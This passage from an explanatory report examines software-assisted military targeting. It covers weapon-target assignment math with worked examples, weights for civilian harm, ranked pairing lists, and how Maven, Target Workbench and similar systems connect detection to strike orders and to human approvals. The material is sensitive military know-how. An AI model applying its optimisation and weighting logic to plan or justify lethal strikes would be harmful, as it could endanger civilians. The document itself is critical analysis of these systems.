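Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call AI tools "ideally suited" to allocation. They compare it to parcel delivery, with weapons as packages, bases as warehouses, targets as addresses and aircraft as vans. FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve similar scheduling problems every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that similar software would let an air operations center draft a schedule in minutes and finish reviewing it in a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. Late changes would also be easier, because a computer can work out their effects on tankers, escorts and other strikes faster than a staff can.

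The comparison with parcel delivery works well for routes and timetables but less well for deciding what to send. Each customer needs only one parcel, whereas a target may be hit with three bombs and still survive. A delivery company also wants every parcel delivered, while a commander may be better off not attacking some of the listed targets. Operations researchers accounted for the uncertainty about whether a weapon will destroy its target decades ago, but their basic model still doesn't include the option of not attacking.

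### The weapon-target assignment problem

The mathematical version of allocation is the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, trace research on it to a 1958 paper by Alan Manne. They state it like this:

```
minimize     Σ_j  V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

subject to   Σ_j  x_ij ≤ W_i     for every weapon type i
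             x_ij = 0, 1, 2, ...
```

- *i* stands for a type of weapon and *j* for a target.
- V_j is the value of target *j*, a number that the staff choose.
- p_ij is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys target *j*, so 1 − p_ij is the probability that the target survives it.
- x_ij is how many weapons of type *i* to send against target *j*. These are the numbers the program has to find.
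- W_i is the supply of weapon type *i*.
- Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

For each target, the program multiplies together its chances of surviving each weapon sent against it, which gives its chance of surviving them all. The program multiplies that chance by the target's value to get the value expected to survive, then adds up the results for all targets. The best assignment has the lowest total. Because the targets' combined value is fixed, this is also the assignment that destroys the most expected value.

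### A worked example

There are two targets and two weapons. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. The chances of success are:

| | Target A (worth 10) | Target B (worth 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An obvious method is to serve the most valuable target first. A gets weapon 1, its best match, and B gets what is left. The expected value destroyed is 10 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2 = 10.6. Here are all the ways of using both weapons:

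| Assignment | Expected value destroyed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on A, 2 on B | 9.0 + 1.6 = 10.6 | 7.4 |
| 1 on B, 2 on A | 6.4 + 8.0 = 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Both on A | 10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Both on B | 8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 6.7 | 11.3 |

The best assignment gives A its second-best weapon, weapon 2, so that B can have weapon 1. Taking weapon 1 away from A lowers the score by only 1 point, because weapon 2 is nearly as good against A. Giving it to B raises the score by 4.8 points, because weapon 2 is nearly useless against B. Finding this assignment requires considering both targets together.

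The result depends on the targets' values as well as their order. If B were worth 1 instead of 8, serving A first would score 9.2 and the swap only 8.8. A is the higher priority in both cases. A commander's prioritized target list ranks targets without giving them values, so it doesn't contain enough information to solve the problem. Someone has to turn the ranks into numbers like 10 and 8, and the choice of numbers can decide which target gets the better weapon.

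Adding the target values together also assumes that the value of destroying one target doesn't depend on what happens to the others. But destroying one of two bridges over a river may be worth little unless the force also destroys the other, and destroying a second radar may be worth a lot only if the first survives.

Multiplying the survival chances assumes that the weapons fail independently. Two weapons with a 0.8 chance each would then destroy a target 96% of the time. But if the recorded location is wrong one time in ten, so that every weapon misses, and this accounts for half of each weapon's 20% failure rate, two weapons succeed only 89% of the time. No number of extra weapons can raise the figure above 90%. Sensors have the same problem of shared errors. The basic formula also has no term for the chance that the "launcher" is a decoy or a piece of farm machinery, so a program using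 it will count destroying either one as 10 points.

### Solving large cases

A person can check every assignment of two weapons to two targets by hand, but 20 different weapons can be assigned to 20 targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶, if every weapon is used. Ahuja and colleagues report that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved this assignment problem NP-complete in 1986. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

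Some special cases are easy. If all the weapons are identical, a program can assign them one at a time, each to the target where it adds the most. This method can fail when the weapons differ. In the worked example, the best single shot is weapon 1 on A, but starting with it leads to the poor total of 10.6.

For a long time, researchers mostly relied on heuristics, which find good answers without proving they are the best. Many are still in use, including genetic algorithms and procedures loosely based on bee colonies and schools of fish. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods exactly solved cases with 80 of each and got very close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds.

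Newer exact methods work with packages of weapons. A package is a set of weapons for one target, along with the value likely to survive it. For target A the packages are weapon 1 (1 point survives), weapon 2 (2 points) and both together (0.2 points). The program has to pick one package per target without using any weapon twice. With hundreds of weapons there are far too many packages to list, so the program goes through these steps:

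1. It starts with a small set of packages and solves an easier version of the problem in which it may use fractions of a package.
2. From that solution it calculates a price for each weapon, which reflects how much the plan would gain from having one more.
3. It uses the prices to search for a new package that would improve the plan. If it finds one, it adds it and solves again.
4. When no new package helps, it gets rid of any remaining fractions by adding constraints and splitting the problem into cases.

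Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, used this approach on a laptop for cases with 10,000 targets and weapons, and solved in seconds problems that used to take hours. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran it on an ordinary desktop computer and solved a case with 10,000 targets and 10,000 weapons in about three minutes. Some cases are still difficult. With 5,000 targets, increasing the number of weapons from 5,000 to 7,500 raised the time from 22 seconds to more than 19 minutes.

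These methods of assigning weapons to targets use mathematical optimization, not machine learning. They support the view that allocation suits software, since a program can prove that no other assignment scores better on the same inputs. No staff could do that for a few hundred targets. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, not the inputs, which include success rates from weaponeers and values that someone assigned by judgment.

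### Adding civilian harm

The basic formula has no term for civilians. Suppose that using weapon 2 on target A carries 5 units of expected civilian harm, perhaps because it is a large rocket and there are houses nearby, and that the other pairings carry none. One way to include this is to subtract the harm from the score after multiplying it by a weight, *w*:

- 1 on B, 2 on A: 14.4 − 5*w*
- 1 on A, 2 on B: 10.6

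The two assignments have equal scores when *w* = 3.8 ÷ 5 = 0.76. With the same targets, weapons and houses, the program recommends the assignment that harms civilians at a weight of 0.7, by 10.9 to 10.6, and the other assignment at 0.8, by 10.6 to 10.4.

The weight given to civilian harm is a policy choice, and so are the target values. Neither physics nor intelligence can settle whether the weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. At a weight of 1, the program's answer spares the houses, but a staff that dislikes this answer can reverse it by raising B's value from 8 to 11, without changing the harm weight that a lawyer or a reporter might ask about. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to look at who sets the target values as well as at the harm weight.

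A numerical weight cannot replace the legal rule of proportionality. Under that rule, a commander must judge whether the harm expected from an attack would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated, and there is no fixed ratio for comparing the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise rule out basing a strike decision solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process", but they require commanders to use the damage estimates when judging proportionality.

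Instead of giving harm a weight, the software can set a limit on it. The US military used to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher-level approval, but later dropped the measure. In the example, a limit of 4 units, treated as a ban, would rule out using weapon 2 on A however valuable A was. A limit of 6 would allow the pairing, and its harm would not count against it. A limit is easier to understand and enforce than a weight, but below the limit the program treats 1 unit of harm the same as 3.

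Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a cut-off value was useful because it forced officials to discuss how much harm was acceptable. A weight in a settings menu could prompt the same discussion if senior officials had to choose it and sign for it, but it could also be left at its default without any discussion.

Both methods treat expected harm as a single number. An expected harm of 5 units might mean 5 units for certain, or a 1-in-20 chance of 100 units because a shelter next door might be full. Many commanders would treat these cases differently, but they can't distinguish them from the average alone.

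Optimization can also make errors in the estimates more serious, because it favors pairings whose harm is underestimated. Suppose five pairings would each cause 5 units of harm, but their estimates are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Software that minimizes estimated harm will pick the pairing estimated at 3, even though the estimates are correct on average. The problem can get worse as the software compares more options, which is another reason to collect the accuracy statistics that Lewis asks for.

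### Holding fire

The basic formula gives a program no reason to hold fire. An extra weapon can only lower a target's chance of survival or leave it the same, so it can't make the score worse. Ahuja and colleagues require only that the program use no more weapons than are available, so some can go unused, but leaving one unused doesn't improve the score. Pytlak and colleagues require the program to use every weapon.

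Their experiments compared firing all the weapons at once with firing in three rounds and checking the results after each. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, checking roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets, because the program could aim later shots at valuable targets that had survived earlier ones. With 20 weapons and 80 targets, it made almost no difference. In one set of trials with 40 weapons and 20 targets, an average of about half a target and 13 weapons remained after the second round, and the program had used all the weapons by the end of the third.

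Checking the result of the first shot before firing the second also helps in the small example. Weapon 2 fires at A first, and weapon 1 then fires at B if that shot succeeded or at A if it failed. This raises the expected value destroyed from 14.4 to 14.9.

Pytlak and colleagues suggest saving ammunition by subtracting a penalty from the score for each weapon the program uses. Suppose concern for the houses rules out using weapon 2 on A. It can then only be used on B, where it adds 1.6 points, so the program would hold it back if the penalty were above 1.6. A harm term can also lead the program to hold back a weapon. If A were the only target and weapon 2 the only weapon, the score would be 8 − 5*w*, and at any weight above 1.6 the best plan would be to do nothing.

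The model's tendency to use every weapon makes more sense in air defense, the setting for much of the research, according to Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. When missiles are about to hit a city, an unused interceptor may be worth very little. Even then, a defender may need to save some interceptors for the next attack, and planning for that is much harder. Pytlak and colleagues cite earlier work on this planning problem in which cases with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets took several hours to solve, and they describe the version with random future events as still unsolved at large scale. In attacks on a fuel depot or a parked launcher, by contrast, staff can often wait a day, look again, or leave the target alone.

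### Ranked lists

Users of pairing software usually see a list, not a formula. Knogin's *Effector Matching Engine* (2026), a page of product documentation, describes a typical one. Once someone has confirmed a target, the software scores every available weapon on seven factors:

- whether it can reach the target
- whether it suits that type of target
- whether it is ready to use
- whether it has suitable ammunition
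- whether terrain blocks the line of sight
- the risk to civilians and friendly forces
- how quickly it could take effect

The software combines the factors for each option into one score, then ranks the options and shows the reasons for each score. A person has to confirm an option before anything happens. Knogin, a vendor, says its own product saves about ten minutes per target.

Fuel and tankers would also matter for aircraft. Knogin has no separate factor for them, perhaps because the product's main examples involve artillery and air defense.

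Customers set the weights. Knogin suggests that a force concerned about collateral damage could give more weight to risk, while one in intense combat could give more to speed, and users can save different profiles and switch between them. Choosing a profile is the same kind of decision as choosing between 0.7 and 0.8. Showing the reasons for each score helps, because an officer can see that a howitzer ranked first because of its speed, despite its risk to civilians, but she would still need to know how the list would look under the other profile.

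Combining the factors can also produce absurd results if the software treats basic requirements as just another part of the score. If it takes a simple average of the seven factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a gun that can't reach the target but is perfect in every other way gets 0.86. That ranks it above a gun that can reach the target and scores 0.8 on everything. Sensible designers would remove the first gun before scoring anything. They would also remove options that violate legal limits or no-strike restrictions, which a fast time to target shouldn't be able to outweigh.

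A list for one target leaves out the other targets, which is its most important omission. In the worked example, weapon 1 is the best weapon against both A and B, so it would come first on both lists. The force gets 10.6 if the officer working on A selects it first, but can get 14.4 if the officer working on B does. Both officers would have followed the top recommendation in either case. Knogin's software checks for duplicate attacks, which stops two units from striking the same target but doesn't ensure that weapon 1 goes where it is needed most.

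Young (2005), in *Future Integrated Fire Control*, pointed out that an air defense weapon system that assesses only its own shot can't determine whether it is the best shooter in the force. Young proposed having every unit run identical software on shared data, so that all would produce the same recommendation without waiting for a central headquarters. This works only if the data is the same on every unit. If one ship's data is a few seconds behind, the software on each of two ships may recommend that the other fire.

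A ranking can also hide how close the options are. If the estimates behind the scores could be off by 0.1, the difference between 0.81 and 0.80 is meaningless, yet the software still lists one option above the other. It can list only the options in its database, so a broadcast warning people to leave the farmhouse won't appear unless someone has entered it.

The list rarely includes waiting either, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their doctrine, tell commanders to weigh the intelligence they would gain or lose by striking. A launcher crew that talks carelessly on the radio may reveal where five other launchers are, and killing the crew would end that source of intelligence. Designers could list "do not strike now" as an ordinary option, with its own estimate of what the force would gain and lose by waiting.

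## How do fielded systems join the two steps?

The Maven Smart System carries a target from detection to strike order in one program, but it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project that dealt only with detection. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video when the project started in 2017. Engineers hoped computer vision would point analysts to what mattered. Google was a partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

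The detectors found cars and people well enough, but the staffs receiving the detections still worked with whiteboards and PowerPoint. Stanley says he and his colleagues saw this during Scarlet Dragon, the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercise series, and concluded that the problem was how staffs made decisions. The corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test "did not go especially well". Soldiers and developers from at least 21 companies then revised the software in 90-day cycles. Each round of exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

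Probasco found that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work at the corps and later led Central Command, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by software milestones. This gave developers a reason to connect the steps, since a better detector alone helps only one person in the chain. By 2022, Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

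### The demonstration of March 2026

Stanley showed the whole sequence at Palantir's conference, using a car in a parking lot as the target. Some details come from a Business Insider report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), and the screen labels come from Flecto, a site that transcribes and describes videos.

1. The first screen is a map with satellite imagery. The user can switch data feeds on and off, including one that tracks flights, and narrow the list of possible targets to a single car.
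2. Computer vision draws boxes around vehicles in live video.
3. Three clicks turn a detection into a target record, a card on a board with four columns: Deliberate, Dynamic, In Execution and Complete.
4. The software compares the available forces and ranks them as options for attack. Users can adjust the criteria, which are time to target, fuel, munitions and "AGM Match". The last probably means agreement with the commander's attack guidance matrix.
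5. The user selects an option. The top match is STRYKER1, an armored vehicle with a .50-caliber machine gun and a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds.
6. The user orders the attack without leaving the program, and the presentation shows combat footage of a strike.
7. An assessment screen lists the target as more than 95% destroyed, with no collateral damage.

The columns present deliberate and dynamic targeting as stages that a target passes through, but in doctrine they are two kinds of targeting. None of the four column names refers to validation. Stanley said that each column involves a different kind of decision, so checks may take place inside the columns. But his talk and the screens on Flecto's list include no legal review, no comparison with a no-strike list and no rejected target.

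The ranking criteria don't include harm to civilians either, although risk is one of the seven factors in Knogin's matching engine. CSIS reports that Maven shows users where civilians are, so this information may be on the map without affecting the ranking. In this example, the recommended weapon was a fairly cautious choice, because a machine-gun crew has to see the car before firing at it, while a rocket crew may fire at coordinates from many kilometers away.

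The assessment covers what happened to the car but not whether it was the right car, so if the original detection was wrong, the record would still show a success.

Stanley told the audience that the sequence used to take hours and now takes much less time, but he gave no figure. In his May testimony he wrote that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. These claims may all be true, because they seem to measure different stretches of work, but outsiders cannot compare them without knowing where each measurement starts and stops. A demonstration with one car also shows little about how long a staff takes when its members disagree about a target.

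### What happened to the retyping

On stage, Stanley said that the same work had required "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. His testimony mentions eight disconnected screens. In September he said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). He didn't list them on any of these occasions. Maven automates the tasks of one older program, the Command Post Computing Environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. With some of the older systems, according to CSIS, analysts consulted printouts from terminals in different places.

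Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call retyping slow and error-prone. In a ten-digit military grid reference, a mistyped third digit shifts the recorded target location by 100 to 900 meters.

But a person who retypes a record also has to read it, and may notice that the "barracks" has a sports field painted outside. Nobody would design retyping as a safety measure, yet removing it takes away those chances to notice something. Whether this makes the records better or worse overall depends on the numbers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are wrong from the start, and that people retype each record eight times. Each time, there is a 1-in-200 chance of a new error and a 1-in-20 chance that the typist notices an existing one. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity typists never catch each other's errors.)

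| | Eight retypings | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors that remain | 13 | 20 |
| New typing errors | 39 | 0 |
| Wrong records in total | 52 | 20 |

The shared record has far fewer errors in total, but more of the original errors survive. If typists were ten times as careful, they would add only about 4 errors, and the old method would be slightly better, with 17 wrong records. Such care seems unlikely from tired people on a night shift, who probably also notice fewer than one original error in 20.

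Typing errors scatter strikes more or less at random, and many would fall on empty ground, but an error in the original record, such as a school listed as part of a base, sends an accurate weapon to a building full of people. A force that stops retyping should therefore use some of the time it saves to check that record.

Hundreds of users can open a shared record at once, which gives more people the chance to spot a mistake. But a user of the shared map can assume that somebody else has read the record, whereas a typist had to read it to do the job.

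### Target Workbench

Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes how software can require such a check. Target Workbench is a Kanban board that closely resembles the one in Stanley's demonstration. Factories and software teams use Kanban boards to track work by moving cards from column to column. Here each card is a target, and the columns can run from identification through execution to damage assessment.

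Palantir's customers choose the names of the columns, the actions users can take and the warnings they see. They also decide who has to approve an action when the target or the situation counts as sensitive. Using the same product, one headquarters could require a lawyer's approval for every card, while another could classify most vehicles as not sensitive and let one officer move them along. Whether a Palantir system requires a particular check therefore depends on the customer's settings, which armed forces don't normally publish. Palantir also advertises that users can change the "loop" during operations if events don't match their assumptions. This is useful when a workflow turns out to be badly designed, but staff under pressure could also drop an approval that is slowing them down.

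Several features address problems earlier in the process. The software filters nominations as users make them, using the commander's high-payoff target list to show what they can add to the board. It can also warn users when intelligence is getting old. According to CNN's sources, officials ignored this kind of alert before the strike on the school in Minab.

Users can attach photographs and documents to a card and link its location to the live position of an object. For example, a card linked to a mobile launcher updates its location as the launcher moves. This keeps the card current but creates a new risk. An officer may approve a strike while the launcher is beside a barn, and ten minutes later it may be beside a clinic. Palantir's brochure doesn't state whether the approval then lapses.

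In its brochure, Palantir says the connection to the no-strike list gives users a "complete picture" of a target's surroundings, including protected sites. A sensible headquarters would both show a hospital on the map and prevent anyone from moving the target's card, but Palantir mentions only showing the sites.

An activity log records the changes people make to a card, such as moving it to another column. After a bad strike, investigators could use the log to find out who moved the card and when. The log wouldn't show whether that person had opened the attached photographs first, unless the headquarters also recorded what people viewed.

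Access controls limit what each user sees. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees only the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". This protects secrets and hides cards she doesn't need. But if a new photograph makes her doubt a target already in execution, she may not be able to see its card and would have to find someone who can.

Palantir's board joins the two steps through a feature that lets customers connect "multiple Effector Pairing solutions" to it. Nomination happens on the board, while pairing can be a separate component, possibly from another company. A customer can then replace a poor pairing program without replacing everything else, or run two programs and compare their results. The board may therefore display a ranking whose weights Palantir didn't choose, alongside detections from a model Palantir didn't build. An officer who sees both on one screen could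 easily assume they come from a single system that has been tested as a whole.

### From Maven to the guns

Army gun and rocket crews receive their missions through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), not directly from Maven. Until recently, AFATDS was the only tool that could send a real fire mission to guns and rocket launchers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*, which describes a dry-fire test of newer software.

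Maven gets the information about firing units that it needs for pairing from AFATDS. After a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to AFATDS, which passes the mission to the unit.

*138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) is the unit's account of this arrangement in a real deployment. In early 2024, five of the brigade's soldiers worked beside a Maven field representative at the American air operations center in Qatar. The software filtered the sensor data, and analysts gave the results to operations staff, who checked them against the commander's objective. Once they had confirmed a target, its details could go into AFATDS to generate a fire mission. Maven also connected the team in Qatar with the brigade's fire control element in Jordan, which directed the guns. The two groups had to rely on the shared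 record for whatever they didn't discuss by voice or chat.

Pairing may happen twice on this route. New versions of AFATDS will also help match targets with "shooters", according to the U.S. Army's *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*. If Maven recommends one battery and AFATDS, using more recent ammunition data, recommends another, the disagreement could be a useful warning. But it could go unnoticed if Maven's fire order already names a battery and AFATDS accepts it.

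Other weapons need different connections. A Palantir representative gave Janes the example of an aircraft whose fire control computer receives a message, after which the pilot only has to release the missile.

### How far Maven has spread

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The deadline was September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Stanley described the change as under way in May, but eight days before the deadline Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described it as an order, not a finished change. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related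 program, the Joint Fires Network, in its 2027 budget.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. Every combatant command has it. Stanley wants to extend it to more than three million people across the department.

These numbers don't show how many people use Maven to choose targets. A contract announced in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) gives every Marine access, including those in supporting jobs. The Pentagon is also adding data on logistics, readiness and budgets, so many of the new users may never see a target card. The Army has been developing an eight-hour training course for Maven operators, whereas analysts who estimate collateral damage take five days of classes and exams on that one task.

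Logistics data could also improve pairing. Stanley said the war with Iran showed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. A pairing program that has data only on what is available today can recommend a scarce missile that the force will need next month.

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (*Project Maven*, encyclopedia article). Poland signed its contract in November 2026. It will pay $300 million over five years (*Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*, Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) and run the software under the name Saturn (Jones, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*, 2026). Compatibility with NATO's systems was a key reason for the choice, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON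 zdecydował* (2026).

Compatible software makes it easier for allies to exchange target records, but it doesn't settle their disagreements about what the records mean. The United States and NATO define "target" differently, and they disagree about when a hospital loses its protection. An allied headquarters could receive a card marked "approved" by an American one without any statement of the American reading of the law behind the approval.

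### Ukrainian and British systems

Drone crews, soldiers and other sources report enemy positions to Ukraine's Delta system, which shows them on a map shared by units across the front. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count Delta among AI decision-support systems, though they caution that these systems differ substantially. Delta mainly automates gathering and sharing the information that leads to a nomination. Its developers have added tools for drone video and for managing targets, but it isn't publicly clear how often software, rather than a commander or drone crew, now proposes which weapon to use.

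GIS Arta, another Ukrainian program, helps with pairing rather than nomination. An observer or drone crew finds the target and enters its location, and the software helps direct the request to a suitable artillery unit. Because a person nominates the target, the program doesn't need a detector that can tell a launcher from a tractor, but it will pass on a mistaken nomination as quickly as a correct one. Journalists have compared it to a ride-hailing app. If it handles each request separately, as the comparison suggests, it could send the best gun to the first target when a second target needs it more. The rule it uses to choose a unit isn't public, and neither is how often commanders overrule it.

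The British Army's Asgard, which soldiers tried out in Estonia in 2025, is closer to Maven in ambition. It links sensors, AI software and weapons, including attack drones, so that a detection can quickly lead to a proposed strike. Software helps with both steps, and the Army says a soldier makes the final decision. Asgard combines equipment from many suppliers, which should make a weak component easier to replace. It should also make the combination harder to test, because an update to one company's detector can change what another company's pairing software recommends. Public descriptions focus on speed and omit how often Asgard identified the wrong object, how it ranked weapons and how many of its proposals soldiers rejected.

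## Where do human decisions sit?

People make about a dozen decisions between the first photograph of the launcher beside the barn and the missile strike that destroys it. Several of the most influential decisions come weeks earlier, before anyone has found the launcher, and the people who make them may never open a target record.

Public debate mostly concerns the last decision or two. With a human "in the loop", the system can't proceed to a strike until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when nobody responds, because the first system waits and the second fires. Weapons that work roughly in the second way have existed for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that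 mode on. Operators may have only seconds to decide about an incoming missile, but they usually have longer for a parked launcher.

### The decisions in order of time

Headquarters differ, but in a system like Maven the decisions come in roughly this order:

| When | Who decides what | What that person sees | What the software has already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Commander sets priorities, identification standards and who may approve what | Plans and intelligence assessments | Very little |
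| Before | Developers and staff set confidence thresholds | Test results, often from other places | Which kinds of object the detector can find |
| Before | Staff set target values and ranking weights | Priority lists, perhaps sample rankings | Which factors can have a weight |
| Before | Intelligence staff maintain the no-strike list | Maps and reports | How the list stores a location |
| Before | Headquarters chooses the required approvals and warnings | A settings page | Which settings exist |
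| During | Analyst confirms or rejects a label | An image with a box and a score | Which images and boxes appear |
| During | Validation authority accepts the target | The target record | Which detections reached the queue, and in what order |
| During | Commander accepts the damage estimate | A radius, nearby objects, a casualty figure | The calculation behind the figure |
| During | Legal adviser makes a recommendation | The record and the estimate | Which evidence is in the file |
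| During | Operations officer chooses an option | A ranked list | The ranking, and which options it omits |
| During | Commander or delegate authorizes the attack | A summary | Most of what the summary contains |
| During | Crew or pilot releases the weapon | A sensor picture, or only coordinates | The format and content of the message |
| After | Analysts assess the result | New images | Which target record to compare them with |

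The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to make many of the decisions early, especially about time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or fleeting that the commander accepts extra risk to hit them quickly. Only the joint force commander can put a target in that category. The Joint Chiefs recommend then giving strike authority to the command post with the best information and direct contact with the crews, which may be a subordinate one.

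When the expected collateral damage exceeds criteria set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The referral depends on an estimate, so if the record mislabels a school, the estimate will be low and the people handling the case will see no reason to refer it.

Some reviewers can object to a strike but can't stop it. The intelligence agencies that vet a target report their doubts, but those doubts don't limit the commander's authority to attack. The legal adviser's role is also only advisory. According to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the British campaign group Drone Wars that cites Military Times, Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. This saves the lawyer some writing, but the draft argues for the strike, so she has to find the arguments against it elsewhere.

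Doctrine also requires people to identify the target twice. Staff first establish what it is when they fix its location. The force then checks again just before the attack and keeps checking during it. This second check is the last chance to notice, for example, a school bus beside the target. A pilot whose aircraft has a camera can make the check, but a rocket crew with only a grid reference needs someone else to look.

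After the strike, analysts check whether it hit and make a first estimate of the damage. Staff don't normally recommend another attack on that basis alone, though a commander may authorize one after a confirmed miss. Someone should also decide whether a bad result means the software's settings need to change. Drone Wars, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the Minab strike Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it.

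### How one setting governs thousands of cases

An officer who lowers a detector's threshold, or decides that vehicles don't need a lawyer's approval, affects every later case of that kind, whereas rejecting a nomination affects only one target. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the war with Iran. If a wrong setting had affected 2% of them, that would have been 260 targets.

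Reviewers may find it hard to notice that a setting is wrong. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 1,000 targets a day, or 50 each. With the same 2% error rate, each reviewer gets about one bad target a day, which looks like an isolated mistake. Somebody has to compare all 20 bad targets to see what they have in common. Reviewers also can't correct errors in what they never see because of the settings, such as a launcher that scored just below the threshold or a safer weapon that the software filtered out.

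Still, deciding early has advantages. People can consult lawyers and try out alternatives, and a rule they agree on calmly will still apply late at night. The UK Government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) goes further. Its criteria for a planned British network of sensors, decision-makers and weapons include "assume automation; prove trust" and "policy-as-code", which means rules that software enforces. A rule such as "no rockets within 200 meters of a clinic" would then hold however tired the staff were. But written policies often contain words like "normally" and "where feasible", and the programmer who turns them into code has to pick a meaning. The programmer therefore becomes one of the decision-makers, though probably not one listed in the approval process.

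### What one "approve" click covers

Suppose an officer opens the launcher's card, sees a recommended rocket battery and clicks "approve". She has accepted at least eight claims:

- The object is a launcher.
- It is still beside the barn.
- The commander wants launchers attacked.
- Nothing protected is too close.
- The expected harm to the farmhouse is acceptable.
- The attack is lawful.
- This battery is the right one to use.
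- Attacking now is better than waiting.

If each claim is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight are right in only 85% of cases. (The 98% is invented.)

Doctrine also combines several decisions in the "target" step of the kill chain, which includes validation, weaponeering and the decision to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. Software can gather the results on one card. The officer may reasonably trust items that a colleague has checked, but she needs to know which those are and which a program filled in.

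A single button for both target and weapon doesn't allow partial disagreement. If an operator accepts the target but dislikes the rocket, she has to either approve both or reject both. With separate buttons, she could send the pairing back for a different weapon, and investigators could later see which decisions she had made. That wouldn't guarantee that she thought about each one, since a person in a hurry can click eight times in four seconds.

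Commanders approved targets in bulk long before AI. The air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and the commander rules on the whole list after a briefing. He is formally in the loop for every target but in practice relies on his staff for nearly all of them, which works if someone below him examined each one.

### Three days or one sitting

In deliberate targeting, the decisions are spread over the air tasking cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give this notional timetable, in which some stages overlap:

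| Hours before the day of the strikes | Work |
|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Commander's guidance |
| 60 to 36 | Target development and nomination |
| 48 to 18 | Weaponeering and allocation |
| 18 to 12 | Writing and sending orders |
| 0 | The 24-hour day of strikes begins |

Different people handle the fuel depot at each stage. An analyst who finds something odd in the first day's images still has time to reach the planners before the orders go out. But commanders have long disliked the delay. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become priorities.

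The delay can also make strikes less safe. If the target list is locked 36 hours before a 24-hour day of strikes begins, an attack at the end of that day comes 60 hours after the lock. Families can move into an empty building in that time. Under doctrine, staff therefore reconfirm planned targets during operations and change or cancel an attack if the situation has changed.

In dynamic targeting, staff may go from detection to choice of weapon in one sitting. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that coordination and approval may be "much abbreviated". The information is fresher than in deliberate targeting and may include live video, but fewer people have had a chance to question it. "On-call" targets combine both methods, since planners work out the attack in advance and a crew carries it out when the target appears.

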